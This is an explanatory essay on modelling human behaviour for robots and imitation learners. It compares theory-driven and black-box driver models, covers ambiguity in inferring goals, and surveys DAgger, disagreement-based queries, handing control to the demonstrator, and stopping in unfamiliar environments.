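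Ho and Griffiths describe a similar pattern in later work on more than 10,000 pairs, where a mixture of classic theories matched an unconstrained network and reached high accuracy far faster.

The advantage fades in these tests because the training and test gambles come from the same source. As the human data grow, they fill the gaps between the recorded gambles, and the network no longer needs BEAST's predictions. But if the human data never include a certain kind of gamble, the network's predictions for it could stay close to BEAST's indefinitely, though more data on other gambles might shift them. The network would then be about as accurate as BEAST on those gambles, and the only way to measure that accuracy would be to ask people to choose between them.

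### Predicting how a driver responds to a merge

A theory can also determine the form of the human model. Suppose a modeller assumes that a driver slows by w/g kilometres per hour when another car is g metres ahead. In the records, she slows by 1 at a gap of 20 metres and by 2 at a gap of 10. Only w = 20 fits, so the model predicts that she will slow by 5 at a gap of 4 metres. A flexible network could fit the same records and predict any slowdown at 4 metres.

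Swamy and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation in 2019 with their simulated robot car. The robot starts in the centre of three lanes, ahead of a human-driven car. Two trucks block the centre and right lanes further on. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will make room if it does. It loses time if it waits for her to pass.

The theory-of-mind model assumes that the driver wants to make progress, avoid other cars, stay in her lane and on the road, and drive smoothly. It learns how much weight she gives to each aim, then predicts her actions by computing the best plan under those weights. The black-box model is a neural network with three layers of 128 units. Both models first learned from records of her driving alone, which covered the basics of driving but not her responses to another car. They then learned from different kinds of interaction.

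| Interaction data | Robot with black-box model | Robot with theory-of-mind model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits for the human to pass | Merges in front |
| Robot drives nearby at a constant speed | Doesn't improve | Improves further |
| Robot follows its own plans and learns from the results | Doesn't improve | No test |
| Same, plus records of a robot that already plans perfectly | Reaches similar reward with about ten times as much data | No test |

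In the constant-speed data, the human hardly needs to adjust, and the black-box model couldn't extrapolate from this to a driver who yields to a merging car. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help. Its model gave it no reason to try merging, so it never saw the human yield and the model stayed wrong. A human model can stay wrong in this way whenever its own predictions determine which data it receives.

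The theory-of-mind model did well from the start because it was built on the assumption that drivers try to avoid collisions. But records of someone driving alone can't show how much that driver cares about avoiding them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that, with a different starting value and no interactions in the data, this model could have failed in the same way as the black-box model. Its success without interaction data therefore came mostly from the assumption, which happened to be right.

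The simulated human was also an ideal subject for the theory-of-mind model, since she planned by the method it assumed, had the same aims, and knew the robot's plan in advance. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with drivers who broke these assumptions in eight ways. For example, one had blind spots, and another looked only one step ahead instead of five. Others panicked when a car came close behind, or tried to stay in front of the robot.

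The theory-of-mind model did better at first with every changed driver for whom results are reported. The black-box model, which was usually given the idealised data, caught up in most cases but never overtook it. Both models were also trained on the original driver and then tested on the changed ones without further training. The theory-of-mind model usually did better, partly because some of the changed drivers were slower and so easier to merge in front of.

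These results aren't strong evidence that the theory-of-mind model predicted the changed drivers more accurately. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and with an accurate prediction, merging would have seemed like a bad choice over that short period, even though it was beneficial over the whole drive. The wrong prediction happened to compensate for the short planning horizon.

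Swamy and colleagues say the errors could just as easily have made things worse in another setting. They expect black-box models to win in general once they have enough of the right data. They chose this task because the human's response matters in it. In an earlier version, where the robot approached from behind to make the human move over, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

The experiment shows that a correct theory can replace a great deal of data, and that a black-box model can fail to extrapolate from mild interactions to strong ones. None of the tests involved human drivers, so they don't show whether current theories are close enough to real driving to give the same advantage.

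### What a wrong theory costs

A theory is less useful to a modeller when it is misspecified. If the driver in the earlier example slams on the brakes whenever a car is within 5 metres, the formula w/g gives the wrong answer at 4 metres, however precisely the modeller measures w. Retraining the model with new random seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because every run would make the same mistake.

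A small error in the theory might be tolerable if it caused only a small error in the conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether it does for models that infer a person's goals from her actions. They represented her goals as a list of numbers θ, such as the weights on progress and safety, and asked how far the inferred numbers can be from the true ones.

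When actions are continuous, an assumed model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour, in every state and for every possible goal, and in the worst case the squared error in θ is still more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, a driver almost never turns the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees, so a sharp spike in probability at that angle hardly affects her overall behaviour. But if 12.3 degrees is in the dataset, the spike strongly affects which goals seem most likely.

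Real people probably don't have spikes in just the wrong places. Hong and colleagues therefore prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their goals:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The average on the right is over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the goals change. It depends on a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a goal gets stronger, strengthening the goal further doesn't make it more attractive again. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the average squared error in θ is at most 0.04, or a distance of about 0.2.

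The condition fails even in some simple navigation problems, but it seems to hold often enough to be useful. In experiments with simulated biases and with people playing the video game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred goals.

This guarantee is incomplete for predicting how people act in new states. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of goals fits the data best, and they measure errors in the goals rather than in later behaviour. They note that some environments can greatly amplify a small error in the goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the assumption of unique goals. For the standard models of how goals lead to actions, it derives how much ambiguity remains and exactly how a person's behaviour can differ from the model without making the inferences wrong.

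### Many goals can explain the same behaviour

Explaining behaviour by goals also creates a new ambiguity. A theory-of-mind model has two parts: a *reward function* R, which represents how much the person values each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into a policy and includes the person's mistakes and biases. The person's behaviour shows only the combined result, p(R).

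*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. A policy alone therefore reveals little about the reward function behind it. If we know that the driver always brakes for pedestrians, the following explanations all fit.

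| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid hitting the pedestrian | Takes the best action for her goal |
| To hit the pedestrian | Takes the worst action for her goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |
| To do whatever is on the list | Takes the best action for her goal |

The driver's actions don't rule out the last three, but we reject them because of what we already assume about people.

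Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't do the same job. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the second explanation needs only the program for the first and two minus signs, one for the goal and one for the planner, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

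List-based explanations are also short. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a fixed list. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is 1,000 bits long and the list-based explanation is 1,020. A sensible explanation must also specify which of the driver's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. If that brings its length to 1,300 bits, and each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the list-based explanation is 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

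These figures are invented. The least certain part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations are longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples, such as how hard it is to specify the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, but present it as a conjecture. Perhaps the shortest program for human behaviour consists of sensible goals and a fairly good planner. Even then, another program could run that one and copy its output into a list with only a little more code, so simplicity would favour the sensible explanation only slightly. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

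They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree in their judgments of each other, so they presumably share many of these assumptions.

### When the choice of explanation changes a prediction

The explanations in the table produce the same policy in every state, so a modeller who only wants to predict the driver can use any of them. In practice, modellers know only part of a person's policy, and explanations that agree on that part may disagree elsewhere.

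Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have an even stronger one. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she probably will because her cards are so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he probably will because he is so confident. Both explanations predict the call. But if she could see that Bob's hand was weaker than hers, she would still call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

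The driver's braking can hide a similar difference. Count mark 20 as the crossing, and suppose that the car needs four marks to stop on a dry road and six on a wet one. Two drivers both brake at mark 12 on dry roads:

- Anna wants to stop four marks before the crossing, and she judges the stopping distance correctly.
- Beth wants to stop right at the crossing, but she believes that the car always needs eight marks to stop.

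If all the records come from dry roads, the two drivers look the same. On a wet road, Anna brakes at mark 10, but Beth still brakes at mark 12. A theory-of-mind model that assumes drivers judge distances correctly will predict that both brake at mark 10 on a wet road, which is wrong for Beth.

Anna and Beth would also brake at different points if they had better information. If the car displays its true stopping distance on a dry road, Anna still brakes at 12, but Beth now waits until 16. A delivery robot that expects Beth to brake at 12 could pull out in front of a car that hasn't started to slow down.

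Records from wet roads and from cars with the display would show which of these predictions are right. They still wouldn't rule out a driver who has the opposite goals and always chooses the action that serves them worst. That possibility matters when the model is used for more than prediction. A car that brakes on the driver's behalf needs a correct model of her goals, because it should stop four marks early for Anna and at the crossing for Beth.

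## Finding and narrowing the ambiguity: queries, broader data and abstention

Any assumption that fills a gap in the demonstrations may be wrong, so it helps to know which gaps affect the predictions. A modeller can look for these gaps by training several policies that fit the demonstrations equally well and checking where their predictions differ. Changing only the random seed produces a small part of the range of policies that fit, so some researchers train the policies to differ from one another.

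### Training policies to disagree

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several copies of the same network at once and penalised them for relying on the same inputs. They measured reliance by the *input gradient*, which lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty for each pair is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if both networks respond to the same inputs in the same proportions, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

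In the records where it rained every night and never by day, a policy that responds only to rain has the gradient (1, 0) and one that responds only to darkness has (0, 1), so the penalty for this pair is 0. Pairing either with a policy that responds equally to rain and darkness would give a penalty of 0.5. Training therefore favours the first pair, whose policies fit the records equally well but predict different behaviour on a wet afternoon.

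An image has thousands of inputs, so networks can also avoid the penalty by each relying on a few different pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added another penalty for responding to changes that don't occur in natural images. They needed unlabelled images to learn which changes do occur, preferably images from the conditions the networks would later face. This limits what the method can find. If the unlabelled records also contained only wet nights and dry days, rain and darkness would never vary separately, and the added penalty would discourage a policy from responding to just one of them.

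They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label, but in each test only one was. The table gives the share of correct answers; guessing would score 50 percent.

| Picture that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse networks | Trained on the test conditions |
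|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | About 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training produced a network that used a few pixels of the digit and ignored the other three pictures. The third column gives the result of the best of the eight networks on each test. It shows that a suitable network was among the eight, but a modeller with only the training data couldn't have identified it.

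A small amount of new data may be enough to choose between models that fit the same data. Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images, then tested them on images from other hospitals. The best classifier for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another. But when they set aside 1 percent of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the classifiers' accuracy on those images correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set.

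In 2026, Goel and colleagues used a newer form of the idea that looks for disagreement directly in the states that will arise in use. They sampled policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations, then repeatedly picked the one whose predictions on recordings from a new environment differed most from the main policy's. This method avoids differences that never affect an action, but it requires recordings from the new environment.

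### Why agreement proves little

Disagreement between policies that fit the records equally well shows that the records don't determine which policy is right. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the policies may share a bias. If ten policies each had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong in some state, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion, but that chance could still be 10 percent if they all rely on the same cue.

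The tumour classifiers show that agreement between models can be misleading. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4 percent and varied by only about 0.1 points between random seeds, which would suggest almost no ambiguity. With their method, the best of 12 classifiers built on the same network averaged 82.5 percent. On the collages, the usual way of combining several networks' predictions failed completely.

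Policies trained to differ still come from one model class. Only one threshold rule fitted the records at the side road, so this method couldn't have revealed that rule's error there.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A modeller who knows where the policies disagree can ask the driver what she would do there. After the first camera's records, nine threshold rules remain, with k from 7 to 15. The best question splits them about evenly. If she in fact starts braking at 12, the questions might go as follows.

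| Would you brake at… | Answer | Thresholds that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (before any question) | | 7 to 15 |
| mark 10? | No | 11 to 15 |
| mark 12? | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| mark 11? | No | 12 |

Three questions are enough for seven of the nine thresholds, and the other two need four. No strategy can guarantee fewer than four, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight thresholds. A modeller who started at mark 7 and worked forwards might need eight questions.

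With the lookup table, each answer also halves the number of policies that fit, but that number starts at 256, so the modeller needs all eight missing answers. An answer at mark 10 gives no information about mark 11. The gap widens when the modeller adds wet roads, for which there are no records. The lookup table then needs 28 answers, separate thresholds for dry and wet roads need at most nine, and one threshold for both still needs at most four.

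The assumption that reduces the number of questions can also hide a mistake. A driver who brakes at marks 7 and 8 for the side road, and otherwise only from 12 onwards, would give the same three answers as in the table. The modeller would conclude that k is 12 and be wrong at both marks. To guard against this, the modeller can ask a few more questions whose answers the remaining rule already predicts. Asking about one of the five remaining hidden marks, chosen at random, has a 40 percent chance of exposing the error, and asking about two has a 70 percent chance. Asking about all five would bring the total to eight questions, as many as the lookup table needs.

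If the driver's choices vary, a single answer can't rule out a policy that gives both actions some probability. The modeller then has to use Bayes' rule to update the odds between policies and may need to ask about the same mark many times.

### Labelling the states a policy reaches

The modeller may not know in advance which states a policy will reach. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, finds them by running the policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the procedure:

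1. The person drives, and the modeller fits a policy to the records.
2. The policy drives, and the modeller records the states it reaches.
3. The person labels each of these states with the action she would take.
4. The modeller adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and fits a new policy.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the modeller keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

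In the lane-and-verge example, a cloned policy with an error rate of 0.001 per step would have about an 86 percent chance of reaching the verge at least once in 20 drives of 100 steps. The driver can then label that state, which never appeared in her own drives, "steer back".

Ross and colleagues bound cloning's extra loss over T steps by T²ε, where ε is the error rate on the expert's states. For DAgger, the bound is uTε plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Here u is the recoverability defined earlier, and ε is the error rate of the best policy in the class on all the states visited during training. In the lane-and-verge example, u is one step, so with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound for cloning is 10 lost steps and the main term for DAgger is 0.1.

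The two error rates can differ because a model class may contain a policy that matches the driver in her lane but none that also matches her on the verge. In that case, ε is higher for DAgger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists the error achievable on the visited states among the conditions for DAgger's improved bound.

DAgger still misses any state that none of its policies reaches. If every policy brakes at mark 12, nobody labels mark 16. Early policies make more mistakes and so reach more unusual states. Ross and colleagues suggest letting the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, because those states may be irrelevant once the policy improves. But if a planner uses the policy as a human model, those may be the states that matter. The delivery robot would also need to take part in data collection, because it can create such states.

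### When answers differ from actions

A label in DAgger answers a hypothetical question. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* phrases the question roughly as whether the expert agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead. That question is right for training a robot, but "should" is a problem when modelling a person, because people often know what they ought to do and do something else. A drowsy driver who drifts onto the verge may stay there for several seconds, but if she is shown a photograph of the verge, she will say that she would steer back.

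The conditions also differ, because a person labelling recorded frames has time to think, can't feel the car move and faces no danger. The modeller can roughly estimate the error by also asking about states where the driver's actions were recorded. If she says that she would brake at mark 10 but has always braked at 12, her answers about other marks may be too cautious as well. The difference might change at mark 16, where she would have much less time.

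Letting the person act in the new state avoids a hypothetical question, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between the policy and the expert can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give good corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over, but long stretches of human control can move the system far from the states the policy reaches by itself. The labels also come mostly from moments when the person thought something was going wrong, so a state that looked safe to her may have no label.

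Labelling every state also takes a lot of work. Twenty rounds of ten drives, with 100 steps per drive, would require 20,000 labels. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a variant that needs fewer labels because it limits requests for help to novel states, where the policies in a group disagree, and risky states, where the robot seems unlikely to finish its task. Like any method based on disagreement, the novelty check won't trigger a request for help when the policies share a bias.

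### Varied states against more data

The best recent evidence that the variety of data matters, not just the volume, comes from *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026), which trains a robot to push objects aside to reach a target in a cluttered space. The robot learns in simulation, using labels from a teacher program that has access to every object's position. The robot's arm often blocks its camera, so it has less information than the teacher.

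The robot succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when all the labelled states came from the teacher's own runs, and 87.8 percent when the labels covered states that the learner had reached. Both versions used 26,373 labels, so the improvement didn't come from more data. The teacher's runs contain few of the situations that follow a badly judged push, and the learner makes many such pushes.

This is strong evidence for collecting states that the learner reaches, but only in one kind of task. It is weaker evidence about learning from people, because the teacher is a fixed program that recommends the action it would take itself. A person's labels might be less reliable, which could make the advantage smaller.

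A modeller can also broaden the demonstrations by disturbing the person during them. A method called DART does this by adding noise that the expert has to correct for. Suppose a driving simulator pushes the car onto the verge with probability 0.01 at each step. Fifty drives of 100 steps would then contain about 50 recoveries, where ordinary drives contained none. These recoveries show what people do rather than what they say they would do, although people may drive differently once they expect to be pushed.

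Variety in the data helps only if it separates the explanations the modeller wants to tell apart. In the robot shortcut experiments described earlier, giving each task its own camera viewpoint added variety but made the shortcut stronger. To find out whether rain or darkness makes a driver brake early, data from a few wet afternoons is more useful than data from a thousand wet nights at new crossings. Deliberately changing one input, such as switching the brake light on by hand, gives the most informative evidence, but a modeller can't do that with every input.

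### Handing over when plausible policies disagree

The remedies so far try to remove the ambiguity before anyone relies on the policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that keeps learning while it acts and hands control to the person it imitates, the demonstrator, when plausible policies disagree.

The imitator starts with candidate policies and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the candidates by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005, it drops the last candidate, because 0.005 is less than 1 percent of the three probabilities' sum.

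The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. Suppose three candidates brake with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and otherwise carry on. The lowest values are 0.3 for braking and 0.1 for carrying on, so the imitator brakes with probability 0.3, carries on with probability 0.1 and hands over with the remaining 0.6. If all the candidates gave the same probabilities, the lowest values would sum to 1 and the imitator would never hand over.

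Suppose the imitator starts with the nine threshold rules that fit the first camera's records, all with equal prior probability, and drives towards a waiting pedestrian. It would carry on at marks 1 to 6 under all nine rules, so it acts alone. At mark 7, it would brake under one rule but not the other eight, so it hands over to the driver. She carries on, which rules out k = 7. The same happens at each mark until she brakes at 12, which leaves only the correct rule. This takes six handovers, compared with three well-chosen questions, because the imitator can't choose the order in which states arrive.

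Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees, in which w is the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy:

- The true policy stays among the plausible candidates forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum of the cubed handover probabilities, over all time, is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of actions. Handovers must therefore become rare.
- While the true policy remains plausible, an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in control also stays unlikely with the imitator, provided that an action has the same effect whoever takes it.

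With nine rules and α = 0.001, the true policy stays plausible with a probability of at least 99.1 percent. The limit on handovers is about 460 billion, but the imitator needed six. The guarantee shows that handovers eventually become rare, but it's useless for estimating how many a real system would need.

In one simulation, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients, each of whom wanted certain features with certain probabilities. The imitator had 531,441 candidate policies. Over 32,768 steps, it handed over to the demonstrator about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests. Clients would leave if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, and none left in 20 runs.

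This theory doesn't need an environment that restarts. DAgger's analysis lets the learner crash and begin again, which a car on a real road can't do. The theory does need the demonstrator to remain available, even if the imitator queries her less and less often.

The guarantees also require the true policy to be one of the candidates. Suppose again that the driver also brakes at marks 7 and 8 for the side road. At mark 7 the imitator hands over, she brakes, and every threshold rule except k = 7 drops out. That rule is wrong, but with no other candidates left, the imitator has no reason to ask again. If a pedestrian next appears when the car is at mark 10, it brakes without consulting the driver, although she would have carried on.

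Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is often unrealistic. A modeller can make it more plausible by including more candidates, even every program that computes a policy quickly, but each candidate then starts with a lower probability. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, a true policy that is 20 bits longer starts about a million times less probable. If the modeller also lowers α in proportion, the limit on handovers rises by a factor of about 10²⁴.

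### Stopping in an unfamiliar environment

Sometimes nobody is available to take over, but the policy can stop. Goel and colleagues study this case for a policy that moves to an environment where the same actions have different effects. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, needs demonstrations from the old environment that include the actions, and recordings, such as dashcam footage, of the states the same person passes through in the new one.

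For people who always act the same way in a given state, it works as follows:

1. Find the policies that match every action in the demonstrations, and choose any one of them to act.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of the others as *validators*.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator disagrees with it.

Using every policy that fits as a validator would be safe, but with a lookup table the car would stop at every unrecorded state. A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If 19 validators and a stand-in for the true policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy on any trajectory, so the stand-in is strictly first at most one time in 20. The true policy isn't a random draw, but a theorem from game theory extends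 the argument. Some way of choosing 19 validators at random keeps the average rate of late stops on the recorded trajectories below 5 percent, whichever fitting policy is the true one.

The theorem limits how often the policy stops in the old environment and the cost of its mistakes before it stops in the new one. With 21 candidate policies and 100,000 trajectories from each environment, both limits hold together with 95 percent confidence if the computation is exact. The policy stops in at most 2.4 percent of runs in the old environment. In the new one, its cost before stopping exceeds the person's by at most about 10 percent of the largest possible cost of a run.

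There is no general limit on how often the policy stops in the new environment. If the person's states there have nothing in common with the demonstrations, it may stop at the start of every run and still satisfy the guarantee. Goel and colleagues can limit how often it stops only by assuming a limit on the shift between environments. If the probability of any set of state trajectories differs by at most 0.2 between the two, the policy in this example stops in at most about 31 percent of runs in the new environment.

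When people choose at random, the algorithm adds up a measure of disagreement over the whole run, because a small disagreement in one state is no reason to stop. If one policy gives braking a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, a single state adds about 0.01. With a limit of 2, the car would stop after about 200 such states. Random choices also mean that much more data is needed. In the worst case, halving the permitted error takes at least eight times as many labelled examples.

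Goel and colleagues tested this version on a simulated spacecraft that learned to land in calm conditions and then had to land in wind. An expert controller took over whenever the policy stopped. With a suitable limit, the policy rarely stopped in calm conditions but reliably stopped in wind. As they raised the limit, it stopped less often in wind and its landings got worse. They chose the validators by the simpler method described earlier, so the results support the idea but do not test the theorem.

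If no candidate matches the person exactly, the guarantee weakens quickly. Let Δ be the closest candidate's chance of departing from the person's behaviour at some point in a run, measured in the environment where that chance is higher. The limits on stopping and on cost then include a term that grows with √Δ, so a 1 percent chance can add about 10 percentage points. Stopping also has to be safe. A car can pull over on a quiet road, but stopping in the middle of a crossing may create a new danger.

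### What each remedy costs

The remedies need different resources, and they fail in different ways.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training policies to differ | Computing time and unlabelled data from the new conditions | Those data show the differences that matter |
| Well-chosen questions | A few answers, or many if the class is flexible | Answers match actions, and the class contains the true policy |
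| DAgger | A label for each state reached, and the risk of running a poor policy | Answers match actions, and later use involves similar states |
| Recording varied situations | Finding or staging them with real people | The modeller can foresee which situations will matter |
| Handing over | A person on call while the policy runs | The candidates include the true policy |
| Stopping | Unfinished tasks, and recordings from the new environment | Stopping is safe, and some candidate is close to the true policy |

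A structural assumption about how people plan needs no new data, but a wrong one can also cause errors in the methods that depend on a list of candidates. Recording what people do in varied situations depends least on such assumptions. It is probably the best use of a limited budget when modelling human behaviour, and disagreement between policies can help decide which situations to record first.

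When plausible policies often disagree, collecting data to resolve the disagreement can eventually save more time than it takes. Suppose the delivery robot waits whenever the policies disagree about whether a driver will brake, which happens 200 times a day, and each wait takes ten seconds. The robot loses about 33 minutes a day for as long as it works at that crossing. A few days of recording how drivers respond in those situations, with a safety driver or in a simulator, could remove most of the waits. If the disagreement arises only twice a year, letting the robot wait takes less time than collecting the data.
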